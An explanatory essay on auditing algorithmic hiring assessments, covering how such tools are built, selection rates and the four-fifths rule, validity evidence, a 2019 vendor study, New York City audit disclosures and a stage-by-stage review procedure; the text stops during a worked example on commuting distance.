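# Auditing how hiring algorithms are built, not only whom they select

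## How a hiring assessment is built and how its outcomes are measured

A hiring assessment is a test that an employer gives to job applicants to decide whom to consider further. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) traces such tests back to the Chinese civil service examinations, and describes how industrial psychology became a discipline in the early 1900s around the idea that a test could reveal innate ability. In an algorithmic assessment, the applicant answers questions, plays short games or records a video interview, and a statistical model scores the result using patterns found in data about other people, often the employer's current staff. The score helps the employer with screening, the stage between gathering a pool of candidates and interviewing some of them.

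Some large companies build their own assessments, and others buy them from vendors. People who audit these tools for bias mostly compare the pass rates of men and women, or of applicants of different races. That comparison is fairly easy and often revealing, but its meaning depends on what the score measures, which depends on decisions that several people made before anyone took the assessment.

### One assessment from start to finish

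Suppose a company sells ovens and refrigerators to restaurants through 400 sales representatives, 320 men and 80 women. It gets far more applications than its recruiters can read, so it orders an online assessment from a vendor.

The work starts with a job analysis, which describes the job's tasks and the skills they require. A psychologist employed by the vendor interviews sales managers and sits in on some calls, but the managers decide which tasks are core to the job. Here they choose finding new customers and closing deals. They leave out looking after existing customers, although the representatives spend a third of their week on it, so applicants will get no credit for being good at it later in the process.

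Next, the employer and the vendor choose the target variable, the outcome that the model will learn to predict. From the company's records, they could use revenue per representative, the manager's yearly rating, or length of stay. Each reflects something besides ability. Revenue depends on who got the big-city territories, length of stay depends partly on how the company treats people, and a rating is one manager's opinion. According to Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, models that predict performance reviews or salary may attribute to competence what came partly from past workplace bias. The head of sales picks the ratings because every representative has one, so the model's definition of a good salesperson is someone these managers rate highly.

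The vendor now needs training data from people who have both assessment answers and a rating, so the human resources department invites the current representatives to take the assessment. The data therefore exclude people who quit and everyone the company turned down, including those who would have sold well. The vendor's data scientists then clean the records, choosing whether to drop some people, cap extreme values, merge categories or fill in missing answers. If they drop anyone without a full year of ratings, for instance, they also drop the representatives who took parental leave that year.

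The vendor largely decides which features, or pieces of information about an applicant, the model uses as input. This vendor uses sixty questions about work habits and a game that measures reaction time. Some features are proxies, meaning they carry information about a protected trait such as race or sex. A question about unbroken employment would be a proxy for sex, since women more often take time out to care for children. It would still carry that information if sex itself were left out of the data.

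Then a data scientist fits the model. In a simple version the predicted rating is a weighted sum of the features,

ŷ = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ,

where each x is a feature and each w a weight. The computer looks for the weights that make the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual ratings as small as possible. Every representative counts once in that sum, so the men supply four-fifths of its terms. If some habit goes with high ratings among men but not among women, the weights will mostly follow the men. The data scientist also decides how complicated the model may be and whether to constrain it, for example by removing features that open a gap between groups.

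To validate the model, the vendor's psychologist leaves some of the representatives out of the fitting and checks whether the model's scores for them correlate with their actual ratings. This is a sensible check, but these representatives already have the job, and applicants may differ from them. A stronger design would be to give the assessment to applicants, ignore the scores when hiring, and compare the scores with performance a year later. The company would have to wait a year for the results and hire some people the tool would have rejected.

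The employer, usually with the vendor's advice, sets the cut-off, the score above which an applicant passes. The number of interviews recruiters have time for may influence this choice more than anything in the validation study. Finally, recruiters decide how to use the result. If they call applicants from the top of a ranked list, they may fill the vacancies long before they reach the official cut-off, in which case the effective cut-off is the score of the last applicant they called.

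### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool passes or recommends. If 100 men and 100 women take the sales assessment in the first month, and 50 of the men and 40 of the women pass, the selection rates are 0.5 for men and 0.4 for women. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, so for the women it is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

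Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, an impact ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact, the statistical finding that a tool selects one group at a substantially lower rate than another. The sales assessment has a ratio of exactly 0.8, so it does not meet that threshold. If 39 women had passed instead of 40, the ratio would have been 0.78, which is evidence of adverse impact under the rule.

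The rule's main weakness is that it ignores how many people the ratio is based on, so one applicant can change the result. A test of statistical significance takes this number into account. It gives the probability that a gap at least as large as the observed one would occur by luck if both groups had the same chance of passing. By convention, a probability below 0.05 counts as significant. The table shows one such test, Fisher's exact test, applied to four invented results.

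| Men who pass | Women who pass | Impact ratio | Probability of such a gap by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.60 | about 0.65 |
| 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.80 | about 0.20 |
| 500 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 | 0.80 | below 0.0001 |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,800 of 10,000 | 0.96 | about 0.005 |

With ten applicants in each group, the four-fifths rule can flag a difference of two people, which could easily be due to chance. With a thousand in each group, it can miss a gap that chance is unlikely to explain. A significance test can detect that gap, but with enough applicants, even a gap of two percentage points is statistically significant, and the test can't determine whether a gap that size matters. These weaknesses are the reason for reporting both results, but there is no settled way to combine them. Raghavan and colleagues note that scholars disagree on how, or even whether, to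 apply the four-fifths rule through statistical tests.

The impact ratio also depends on the cut-off score. Suppose that men's and women's scores on the sales assessment both follow a bell curve with the same spread, and that the women's average is lower by just enough to produce the pass rates above, 50 percent for men and 40 percent for women. If the company raises the cut-off until only 10 percent of men pass, about 6 percent of women will pass, and the ratio falls to 0.62. If it lowers the cut-off until 90 percent of men pass, about 85 percent of women will pass, and the ratio rises to 0.94. The questions, the model and the applicants are the same in all three cases. An impact ratio therefore applies only to a particular cut-off and pool of applicants, so a vendor cannot promise every client the same figure.

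### What a disparity means in law

Adverse impact is not illegal by itself. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law on discrimination at work, covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin. An employer who deliberately treats applicants differently on one of these grounds commits disparate treatment. Under the theory of disparate impact, a neutral practice, such as giving everybody the same online test, can also be unlawful if it has an adverse impact that the employer cannot justify or could have avoided.

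A disparate-impact case has three steps. First, the plaintiff must show that a particular selection practice causes a substantial disparity. Selection rates and the four-fifths rule apply at this step. If the plaintiff succeeds, the employer must prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. An employer who proves this can still lose if the plaintiff produces a less discriminatory alternative, a procedure with less adverse impact that the employer could have used with little burden on the business.

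Pass rates show only whether there is a disparity. To justify the sales assessment, the company would need evidence that its scores are related to selling ovens. Both sides would need to know what else the vendor could have built in order to argue about alternatives. A version without the reaction-time game might predict the ratings almost as well and pass 47 women in 100, but nobody could learn that from the pass rates of 50 and 40. The legal test therefore already depends on how the assessment was developed, at least in cases that get past the first step.

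### Validity, and for whom

At the second step, the employer presents evidence of validity, which is how well the evidence supports using a score to judge fitness for a job. The standard US account of validity is in the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, issued by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. The law firm Ogletree Deakins points out that the statute contains both the plaintiff's claim and the employer's defense, and that the Guidelines supplied a standardized method of proving the defense. The Guidelines are still in force in late 2026, although a proposal to rescind them has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

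An employer can offer three kinds of evidence under the Guidelines. Criterion validity means scores are related to a meaningful job outcome, such as sales figures. The usual measure is a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. If the sales assessment correlates at 0.29 with managers' ratings, it accounts for about 8 percent of the variation in them (0.29 squared). Content validity means the test has candidates do the kind of work the job involves, such as a mock sales call rather than a reaction-time game. Construct validity means the test measures an underlying characteristic the job requires, such as persistence. The employer must then show both that the questions measure persistence and that selling ovens requires it.

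Criterion evidence is only as good as the criterion, though it looks like the most solid of these because it comes as a number. If the managers underrate women, a model that reproduces their ratings will have a high correlation and will underrate women too. Raghavan and colleagues add that many psychologists dispute how the Guidelines divide validity into types, though there is broad agreement that an assessment needs some form of validation. SIOP (2025), the professional society of industrial and organizational psychologists, argues that without a framework of this kind, "merit" is whatever an individual manager believes it to be.

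A single correlation can also hide differential validity, which means that a score predicts job performance better for one group than for another. Suppose the sales assessment correlates with ratings at 0.35 among the 320 men and at 0.05 among the 80 women. If both groups have the same averages and spread of scores and ratings, the overall correlation is 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.29, the same figure as before. The company could then pass half the men and half the women, for an impact ratio of 1, while choosing among the women almost at random. The selection rates would not reveal that a woman who would sell well has little better chance of passing than one who would not.

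Predictive bias is a related fault, in which scores systematically overpredict or underpredict a group's job performance. Raghavan and colleagues describe a growing consensus that assessments have some predictive validity but often disadvantage minority candidates whose job performance is similar to that of white colleagues. In its principles for personnel selection, the American Psychological Association encourages practitioners to look for predictive bias and explicitly rejects the idea that fairness requires equal outcomes. A psychologist following those principles and a lawyer applying the four-fifths rule can therefore disagree about whether the same tool has a problem.

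All of this assumes that the tool measures something stable. Reliability is the degree to which a tool gives the same person the same score when nothing relevant has changed. The simplest check is to test people twice, perhaps two weeks apart, and correlate the two sets of scores. Low reliability limits validity. In classical test theory, a score's correlation with any outcome cannot exceed the square root of its reliability, so a reliability of 0.49 limits the correlation to 0.7. High reliability does not make a score valid, however. Shoe size, for example, can be measured very reliably but does not predict how well someone sells. Comparing selection rates does not detect unreliability, since even a coin toss would pass men and women about equally often.

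### Two kinds of audit

As Brookings observes, "audit" has no formal definition here, and an auditor may accept statistics the company has prepared, run tests on the company's data, or examine the models directly.

An outcome-only audit compares a hiring tool's results across demographic groups without examining how the tool was made. In the sales assessment, 100 men applied and 50 passed, while 100 women applied and 40 passed. The auditor needs only those four numbers, not access to the vendor's code or an opinion about what makes a good salesperson. A pipeline review, which is roughly what Raghavan and colleagues argued for in 2019, examines every stage of an assessment's development and use, including its outcomes. The reviewer of the sales assessment would ask why the head of sales chose ratings, whose records the data scientists dropped, what the reaction-time game adds, and whether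 the score works for the 80 women. Answering those questions takes documents, data and the vendor's cooperation. The reviewer would still have to count who passed, because the design documents would not have revealed in advance that 40 women would pass.

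## Eighteen vendors in 2019 and the argument for examining development

Raghavan and colleagues wanted to know how vendors build hiring assessments. Vendors keep their models and the employee records used to build them private, so the researchers studied what the vendors had chosen to publish about their methods.

### From 322 companies to 18

The researchers began with the 300 best-funded recruiting start-ups on Crunchbase, a database of companies and their investors, and added 22 companies from two reports on hiring technology. Of these 322, 39 had no English-language website. Most of the others worked at a different stage of hiring, for example by running job boards, and only 45 offered screening assessments. Of those, 22 had no obvious predictive technology or no explicit assessment, and 5 published too little to classify. That left 18 vendors, 14 of which had 50 employees or fewer.

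In April 2019 the researchers searched each vendor's website for answers to the same five questions. They followed every internal link, downloaded the white papers and watched the webinars.

| Question | What the 18 websites disclosed |
|---|---|
| What does the applicant do? (features) | 11 vendors offered questions, 6 video interviews and 6 games, with some overlap |
| What does the assessment predict? (target variable) | Often whatever the client chose, such as performance reviews, sales or length of stay |
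| Whose data did the vendor use? (training data) | 15 offered customized assessments, and 8 of these used data on the client's own employees |
| What has the vendor published about validation? | 5 gave any information, and only 1 of them published several studies |
| What does the vendor claim about bias? | 15 mentioned bias, 7 discussed compliance or adverse impact, and 3 of those named the four-fifths rule |

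The eight vendors that used client data generally let the client choose what the model would predict. Their general statements about fairness therefore covered models not yet built, from records the vendor had not seen. Other vendors customized their assessments without client data. Typically, an expert decided which traits from a fixed list, such as grit or teamwork, mattered most for the job, and a formula combined the applicant's trait scores into one "fit" score. This avoids copying one company's biased ratings. But nobody can observe grit directly, so the vendor has to check its grit score against another psychological test, and tests of the same trait don't agree perfectly.

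Raghavan and colleagues found no clear best practice here. Pooling data from many clients gives a larger sample, but the resulting model may suit none of them well. At the other extreme, two vendors, Good & Co. and Teamscope, sold tools for finding people who would fit a particular team. A company using such a tool could have a separate model for every team, and it is unclear what an audit of one small team's model would measure.

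Information on validation was scarce. Thirteen websites had none, and two more offered only a claim that the vendor had validated its product. Koru gave some description of its process, and pymetrics published a small case study. Good & Co. had the best documentation, with fairly rigorous studies of its personality measures and a detailed comparison of scores across demographic groups. But it published nothing similar for the newer part of its product, the algorithm that used those measures to recommend candidates for "culture fit".

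Claims about bias were easier to find. PredictiveHire said on its website that "AI bias is testable, hence fixable." Knockri said its system was unbiased because its database ensured that there was no benchmark of an ideal candidate. All the concrete claims were about equal outcomes. Some vendors said their tests naturally produced similar scores for all groups, while others, including HireVue and pymetrics, described removing features and retesting when a model showed adverse impact.

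This evidence covers only what vendors published. A vendor could have validated its models carefully without publishing the results, and the researchers acknowledged that they could not identify problems in any particular model. They didn't request product demonstrations, and they left out news articles and conference talks so that they could compare vendors on the same kind of source. The sample also excluded assessments that employers had built for themselves. The study therefore can't establish whether any of the 18 tools discriminated. It does show that the vendors who defined bias defined it as a difference in outcomes, and that vendors rarely gave the public a way to check whether their products worked. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, cites a 2020 study by Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues that found a similar gap between vendors' claims about discrimination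 and their evidence. The two studies examined some of the same vendors, so this support is only partly independent.

### What selection rates leave out

Raghavan and colleagues thought vendors should measure outcomes, but they also wanted someone to ask where the inputs and the target came from and what justified them. Manish Raghavan later developed parts of the argument with Pauline Kim, a law professor. Their 2024 paper, *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, examines the whole family of tests that compare selection rates across groups.

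An impact ratio applies only to the applicant pool it came from, whether that is recent graduates applying for sales jobs in Michigan or high-school dropouts applying for warehouse jobs in New York. Before a tool is in use, the vendor has to guess who will apply, and Raghavan and Kim point out that it can pick a convenient guess. If the tool passes too few women, the vendor can add some highly qualified women to the test data. Using a smaller dataset may also make a statistically significant gap insignificant, but neither change helps real applicants.

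When a recruiter asks a job platform for the ten best matches, nobody has applied, so there is no obvious pool to compare them with. The vendor could use everyone on the platform, everyone in the industry or everyone with suitable qualifications, and each choice could give a different impact ratio.

Outcome tests depend on the applicant pool, which is mainly a reason to repeat them for each job. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues did this with one vendor's data in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) and found adverse impact at some positions. This dependence doesn't by itself favor studying a tool's design. Evidence of validity also depends on the pool, because a score that predicts sales in Michigan may not predict them in New York.

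### Equal rates with unequal accuracy

Differential validity is a more serious problem for an outcome-only audit. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants, and 50 in each group are qualified, meaning they would do the job well. The tool works well for group A, where it selects 40 people, 36 of them qualified. For group B its scores are noise, so it in effect selects 36 people at random, and we can expect about half of them, 18, to be qualified.

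| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 50 |
| Applicants selected | 40 | 36 |
| Qualified applicants selected | 36 | 18 |
| Selection rate | 40% | 36% |
| Qualified applicant's chance of selection | 72% | 36% |
| Unqualified applicant's chance of selection | 8% | 36% |
| Qualified share of those selected | 90% | 50% |

The impact ratio is 0.36 / 0.40 = 0.9, which is above four-fifths, and the difference in selection rates would not be statistically significant. Yet a qualified person in group B is half as likely to be selected as one in group A. The tool rejects 32 qualified people from B and 14 from A.

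If the company hires everyone the tool selects, its managers will also find that nine in ten hires from group A do well, but only five in ten from group B. They might conclude that people in group B are worse at the job, although the two sets of applicants were equally good. If a vendor trained its next model on these hires, the training data would contain the same false pattern.

A tool could end up this way if nearly all its training data came from group A. Raghavan and Kim cite research in which models trained on very unequal amounts of data from different groups performed much worse for some of those groups.

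Once the tool is in use, nobody can complete the table, because the employer never learns how the people it rejected would have performed. It can see the 90 percent and the 50 percent among its hires, but a tool that is equally accurate for both groups could also produce a gap like that if group B had fewer qualified applicants.

The developer is in a better position. Its training data normally contain each person's actual result, and often their demographic group, so it can compare both with the model's score. Raghavan and Kim therefore propose that audits before release report three things in addition to selection rates:

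- how accurately the model predicts the target overall;
- how accurately it predicts the target within each group;
- whether people with the same score have similar results regardless of group, a property known as subgroup calibration.

The second measure, differential validity, would expose the tool in the example if the data included enough people from group B. But it still measures results, and Raghavan and colleagues themselves classify it as outcome-based. The example supports giving auditors access to the vendor's development data, but an auditor could run that test without asking why a feature is in the model.

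### Whether a feature belongs in the model

The rhythm of an applicant's speech might correlate with job performance among current staff without any expert being able to explain why. Even if the correlation is real and selection rates are equal, Raghavan and colleagues see two risks. An unexplained correlation may disappear as time passes or the applicants change. It may also exist because the feature is a proxy for something the employer has no right to consider. A video can contain signs of a person's ethnicity, age or health, and a complex model may use them without anyone noticing.

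The psychologists' professional principles advise practitioners to have a clear rationale connecting scores to what the job requires. Writing one is manageable for a sixty-item questionnaire, but nobody can justify each of the "millions of data points" that pymetrics advertised for each candidate. Some vendors also bought facial analysis from other companies, so they could not audit it thoroughly.

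Examining the features can also help where an outcome test is impossible. Employers don't typically record applicants' sexual orientation, so an auditor has no selection rates to compare. The auditor could still look for questions or signals that reveal an applicant's orientation.

This seems to me the clearest methodological case for a pipeline review, because more outcome data would not answer the question. It also relies most on judgment. Two reviewers who would calculate the same selection rates from the same counts may well disagree about whether speech rhythm is fair to score.

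### Rankings and the cut-off that nobody uses

Calculating selection rates requires that applicants either pass or fail, but many tools rank them. Suppose a tool ranks 100 men and 100 women, and the vendor tests it at a cut-off that passes 80 of each. The impact ratio is 1. But if 18 of the top 20 are men, a recruiter with time for only the top 20 will interview just 2 women, and the impact ratio will be 0.11. Raghavan and Kim warn that a vendor could choose its cut-off precisely because the rates are equal there.

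In 2019 the four-fifths rule had no agreed equivalent for rankings. Computer scientists had proposed several constraints, and LinkedIn used a related approach in its candidate search, but none had official endorsement. Other products fit the rule even less well. A program that extracts skills from a résumé or writes a description of a candidate doesn't pass or fail anyone, though it may influence the person who does.

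An auditor can partly address this by calculating the impact ratio at several cut-offs, but must find out how recruiters use the list to know which cut-off matters. *Applied and Filtered* similarly separates a tool's technical behavior from the outcomes of the hiring process around it.

### How passing removes the need to validate

Under the Uniform Guidelines, an employer has to validate a selection procedure only if it has an adverse impact. Validation is technical and expensive, so a tool that passes the four-fifths rule spares the client work and expense. Raghavan and colleagues write that how to validate then becomes a business decision rather than a legal one. Clients may still demand evidence that a tool works because they want capable staff, but the four-fifths rule gives them no reason to, since a tool that selected candidates at random would satisfy it.

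Vendors probably adopted the rule partly to avoid risk. Raghavan and colleagues suggest another motive. In the last step of a disparate-impact case, if a vendor could easily have reduced a disparity with little loss of accuracy, a plaintiff might present that adjustment as the less discriminatory alternative. Employers therefore have more trouble defending an unadjusted model as models become easier to adjust.

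However, the four-fifths rule has never had the legal force that many developers assume. Federal agencies introduced it to help them decide which cases deserved their attention. According to Raghavan and Kim, a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins and Chen, 2024) argues that the field of responsible AI has mistaken this one part of the law for the whole.

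Events in 2026 have weakened this part of the 2019 argument. On June 9 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice to the US executive branch, concluded that Title VII's disparate-impact provisions are unconstitutional as the EEOC interprets them. Its opinion covers the Uniform Guidelines. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) reports that the office called the validation process in the Guidelines "incomprehensible" and wanted standard practices such as aptitude tests presumed legitimate unless someone proves otherwise. The federal government's personnel agency, OPM (2026), then removed references to the Guidelines from its own hiring regulations.

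If federal agencies stop expecting anyone to validate selection tools, passing the four-fifths rule no longer earns an exemption, and vendors lose a federal incentive to look for disparities. Employers still have some reason to be careful. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), the opinion does not give them a "free pass" to stop monitoring these tools statistically.

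### The reply that human hiring is no better

Vendors and their supporters answer much of this criticism by replying that recruiters also rely on subjective evaluations, learn from a biased history and favor people who "fit", perhaps more than any algorithm does. Raghavan and colleagues take this argument seriously, citing a review of field experiments suggesting that discrimination in hiring had barely declined in 25 years. They also concede that an objective measure of a "good" employee is impossible to define, let alone collect, and that a fully representative sample is not always feasible.

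An employer deciding whether to use a tool should compare it with recruiters, because even a flawed assessment may well be an improvement. But that comparison requires evidence about both, and most of the 18 vendors' websites offered no validation evidence even for the tool. The comparison is also a poor reason not to examine the assessment, since a vendor can let a reviewer read a model's weights, which is impossible with a recruiter's judgment. A vendor that considers its tool fairer than people should want to allow that review.

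The lack of an objective measure is a harder problem, and it affects the critics too. The example above assumed that we knew who was qualified, but in practice "qualified" may mean that a manager gave someone a good rating. Suppose 50 people in each group would do the job well, but managers underrate group B and would give good ratings to 50 people from A and only 30 from B. A model that predicts those ratings perfectly would select those same people. It is equally accurate for both groups when measured against the ratings, so a test for differential validity would not detect the problem. An outcome-only audit would flag it because the impact ratio is 0.6.

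Raghavan and Kim consider it an advantage that comparing selection rates doesn't use the ratings, so bias in them can't distort the result. After deployment, the comparison also describes the people who actually applied, without guesses about the pool. And it can push vendors to look for another model with similar accuracy and a smaller disparity, which recent research suggests may exist.

They therefore recommend keeping selection rates and adding the measures of accuracy and a written record of how the developer defined the target, where the data came from and how it built the model. They also think that passing an audit should not protect a company from later claims of discrimination, since that would reward companies for manipulating the audit. The record matters more if no objective target exists, because somebody at the vendor or the client had to choose one, and a reviewer can at least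 ask why.

### What the public can learn now

The public can see more figures than it could in 2019. New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish selection or scoring rates and impact ratios. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all the audits they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports, covering tools from 22 vendors.

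Much of the information needed to interpret those figures was missing. The researchers couldn't identify the job in 62 percent of the audits. In 86 percent, they couldn't identify the date the employer first used the tool, although the law requires that date. In 83 percent, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. An employer could also publish an audit based on data pooled from several companies, even if little or none of the data came from its own hiring.

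About 16 percent of the reports used test data instead of records of real hiring. In one case a random number generator produced the applicants' scores, so the result gave no information about the product. Vendors also still made sweeping claims. One wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version didn't give the number of applicants in each group.

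The required figures concern results, so an employer can publish them without explaining why the model predicts a particular target or providing evidence that it does so accurately. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) recommends that contracts make vendors responsible for the quality of their training data and for bias in their models. It also recommends that employers tell applicants which hiring stages use automated screening and, in general terms, which factors the algorithm considers. That would give applicants a partial answer to the first question Raghavan and colleagues asked in 2019.

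## What a pipeline review examines at each stage

A reviewer examining how a vendor developed an assessment has to know which documents to request, which tests to run and which results are bad enough to stop the project. Between 2020 and 2023, three groups of researchers and a professional society published guidance that helps with this. The groups came from different fields, and their guidance would help a reviewer catch different faults in the sales assessment described earlier.

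### Four sets of guidance

The most detailed account of the paperwork comes from software engineering. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) describes a five-stage audit for companies in any industry that want to examine their own AI systems before launch. In scoping, an internal audit team asks what the product is for and whom it could harm. In mapping, the team interviews the people who made the decisions and starts a list of ways the product could fail. It then collects the documents the engineers should have produced, such as a datasheet on where the training data came from and a model card reporting how the model performs for different groups. Next it tests the product, starting with the most likely and most serious failures. In the last stage, reflection, auditors and engineers agree on what to fix, and management may decide to abandon the product.

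Everything goes into a design history file. Raji and colleagues borrowed this idea from medical device makers, who must by law document each stage of design. For the sales assessment, the file would show who decided to leave out representatives without a full year of ratings, and whether anyone noticed that this removed people on parental leave. A reviewer could find that decision years later, after the data scientist had left. One weakness is that the auditors measure the product against the company's own declared principles, so a company with undemanding principles has an easier audit.

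In *A Silicon Valley love triangle*, Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2022) warn that an auditor can confirm that a hiring tool works as intended without asking whether the intention makes sense. They propose a matrix with seven entries for each tool: its name, the hiring stage, its goal, its data, how it works, the assumption that makes it seem useful, and where that assumption came from. Humantic, for example, builds personality profiles from résumés and social media. Its underlying assumption, that personality is a good predictor of job fit, rests on an older idea that personality stays stable over time.

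Writing the assumption down can suggest a test. If personality is stable, the score shouldn't change when someone uploads the same résumé in another file format, and researchers have checked this on two personality-scoring tools. The entry on origins is less useful as evidence. Sloane and colleagues trace the assumption behind pymetrics' games to eugenics, because eugenicists also believed that testing could reveal innate ability. That disreputable history is a good reason to check the assumption carefully, but it doesn't show whether the games predict job performance.

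Landers and Behrend (2023), in *Auditing the AI auditors*, draw on psychologists' more than a century of experience in measuring traits and predicting behavior to present a framework of 12 components. Some concern the model, from its source data to its outputs. Others concern how employers, applicants and outsiders discuss and understand it. The rest apply throughout, and include cultural context, respect for the people assessed and the quality of the research behind the developer's claims. A reviewer of the sales assessment would ask whether a validation study of current staff supports claims about applicants, and whether recruiters misread a score of 70 as a 70 percent chance of success. Erdman (2022), in *Meaningful Standards for Auditing High-Stakes Artificial Intelligence*, reports that Landers and Behrend want internal auditors to use the framework during development and independent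 auditors afterwards.

The 2023 guidance from SIOP, the professional society for industrial and organizational psychologists, holds AI-based assessments to the same standards as older employment tests. A vendor following it couldn't excuse a missing validation study by saying that its technology is new. Scores should be fair, clearly related to the job, accurate as predictions of performance and consistent when the same person retakes the assessment. Developers should also document every step and decision so that others can check them.

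### Finding the stage where a disparity enters

Employers rarely use just one tool. Sloane and colleagues give the example of a company that removes gender bias from its résumé screener but finds candidates with an outreach tool that favors men. The screener can only choose among the people who applied, so the pool stays skewed toward men.

Small disparities also compound across stages. An applicant's chance of passing the whole process is the product of the pass rates at each stage, so the impact ratios multiply too. Suppose an outreach tool, a résumé screener and the sales assessment each have an impact ratio of 0.9 for women. Each one satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73, which is below the rule's 0.8 threshold.

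*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, describes an audit that looks for where disparity enters, and rejects a single fairness score for a model. *Applied and Filtered* reports a recent attempt at such an audit, at Barcelona's public employment agency. Analysts at the agency turn an employer's requirements into search terms, a commercial platform called TalentClue returns matching profiles, and the analysts choose a shortlist. Gemma Galdón-Clavell, of the audit firm Eticas, divided the process into seven stages and studied about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs from 2017 to 2022.

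Overall, men and women had statistically indistinguishable results. But for jobs with mid-range salaries, the impact ratio for shortlisting women was 0.786, and for women aged 46 to 55 it was 0.77. Nobody aged 55 or over was in the pipeline, although this group made up 15.6 percent of the city's labor force. Comparing selection rates can't reveal this absence, because a group with no candidates has no selection rate.

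The review also found that the agency didn't document which keywords analysts chose, which profiles the platform left out or why analysts rejected someone, and didn't systematically track what happened after the shortlist. Galdón-Clavell could therefore show where some disparities appeared but couldn't always identify the decision that caused them. The data also lacked candidates' qualifications and work experience, which might explain part of the disparities. She found the disparities by dividing outcome data more finely, so the case supports better outcome testing at least as much as reading design documents.

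### A procedure for the sales assessment

The table combines the guidance into one procedure. The stopping results in the last column are suggestions that a reviewer would adapt to the job.

| Stage | Question | Document or data | Test | Result that should stop deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job analysis | Which tasks matter, and who decided? | Interview notes, task list, records of working time | Have people who do the job rate the tasks independently | The list omits a large part of the job and nobody can justify it |
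| Target variable | Why does this outcome represent good work? | Definition of the target, alternatives considered, results by group | Compare it with a second measure of performance, by group | The two measures disagree about one group and nobody can explain why |
| Training sample | Whose records did the vendor use? | Number of people by group, dates, list of who is missing | Calculate accuracy for each group, with its margin of error | There are too few people in a group to tell whether the score works for them |
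| Data cleaning | What did the data scientists remove, change or fill in? | Log of changes, original and cleaned data | Refit the model using other reasonable choices | Exclusions fall mainly on one group for no job-related reason, or a minor choice changes many results |
| Features | Why should this information predict performance? | List of features with a written reason for each | Refit without the feature, and try to predict protected traits from it | Nobody can give a reason, or the feature adds much disparity and little accuracy |
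| Model choice | What else did the vendor try? | Results for every model tried | Compare accuracy and impact ratios, and retest the same people | An equally accurate model has a clearly smaller disparity, or people's scores change widely on retesting |
| Cut-off | Why this score? | Written reason, distribution of scores | Calculate impact ratios at several cut-offs, including the one recruiters reach in practice | The cut-off has adverse impact and no connection to the performance the job requires |
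| Use | What do recruiters do with the result? | Instructions, activity logs, interviews with recruiters | Follow a sample of applicants from application to decision | Recruiters use the score for a job nobody validated it for, or nobody records the outcomes |

A reviewer should start with the target, because a bad one undermines most of the later tests. Suppose female sales representatives get lower ratings than male ones but bring in the same revenue after adjusting for territory. Managers may be underrating the women, or they may be rating something revenue doesn't measure, such as helping colleagues. The reviewer should therefore ask what the ratings reflect before rejecting them.

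In the training sample, the size of the smallest group matters more than the total. In the earlier example, the score correlated with ratings at 0.35 among 320 men and 0.05 among 80 women. The women's 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about −0.17 to 0.27. The men's 0.35 is outside that range, so the reviewer has good reason to think that the score works less well for women. With only 20 women, the interval would run from −0.40 to 0.48, so the score might work better for women than for men, or might rank women in the wrong order. A vendor with data on so few women could truthfully report that it found no significant difference between the groups, which is why the table treats too little data as a reason to stop.

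Reviewers can easily overlook data cleaning because each choice seems technical. The rule requiring a full year of ratings might remove 15 of the 80 women (19 percent) and 9 of the 320 men (3 percent). The vendor could instead average whatever ratings each person has. The reviewer would ask for both versions of the model and count how many applicants pass under one and fail under the other.

The review has to continue after launch. *Value Sensitive Design for Fair Online Recruitment* (2025) describes a framework, based on job seekers' concerns about fairness, in which developers revise the data and the algorithm in response to problems that emerge in deployment. In Barcelona, the gender gap in shortlisting shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so a 2017 audit would have been a poor guide to the gap in 2022.

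### How to judge a single feature

Kazim, Koshiyama and colleagues (2021) propose in *Systematizing Audit in Algorithmic Recruitment* that auditors check the input data for protected characteristics and proxies for them. A literal ban on proxies would exclude almost everything, since most facts about a person carry some information about their age, sex or race. The reviewer therefore has to weigh how useful a feature is against how much it reveals about protected characteristics.

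Suppose a call center wants to hire people who will stay for at least a year, and its vendor proposes using commuting distance. The call center has records on 400 past hires, half white and half Black.

| | Lived within 10 km | Lived farther away |
|---|---|---|
| White employees who stayed a year | 90 of 120 (75%) | 50 of 80 (63%) |
| Black employees who stayed a year | 42 of 60 (70%) | 80 of 140 (57%) |
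| All employees who stayed a year | 132 of 180 (73%) | 130 of 220 (59%) |

The reviewer first asks how distance relates to the job. Distance is plausibly linked to whether someone stays, because long journeys take time and cost money, but not to how well they handle a call. It is also a rough measure of the journey, since someone who drives 15 km may arrive sooner than someone who takes two buses from 8 km away. If the staff work from home, the justification for using distance disappears and the reviewer doesn't need to examine it further.

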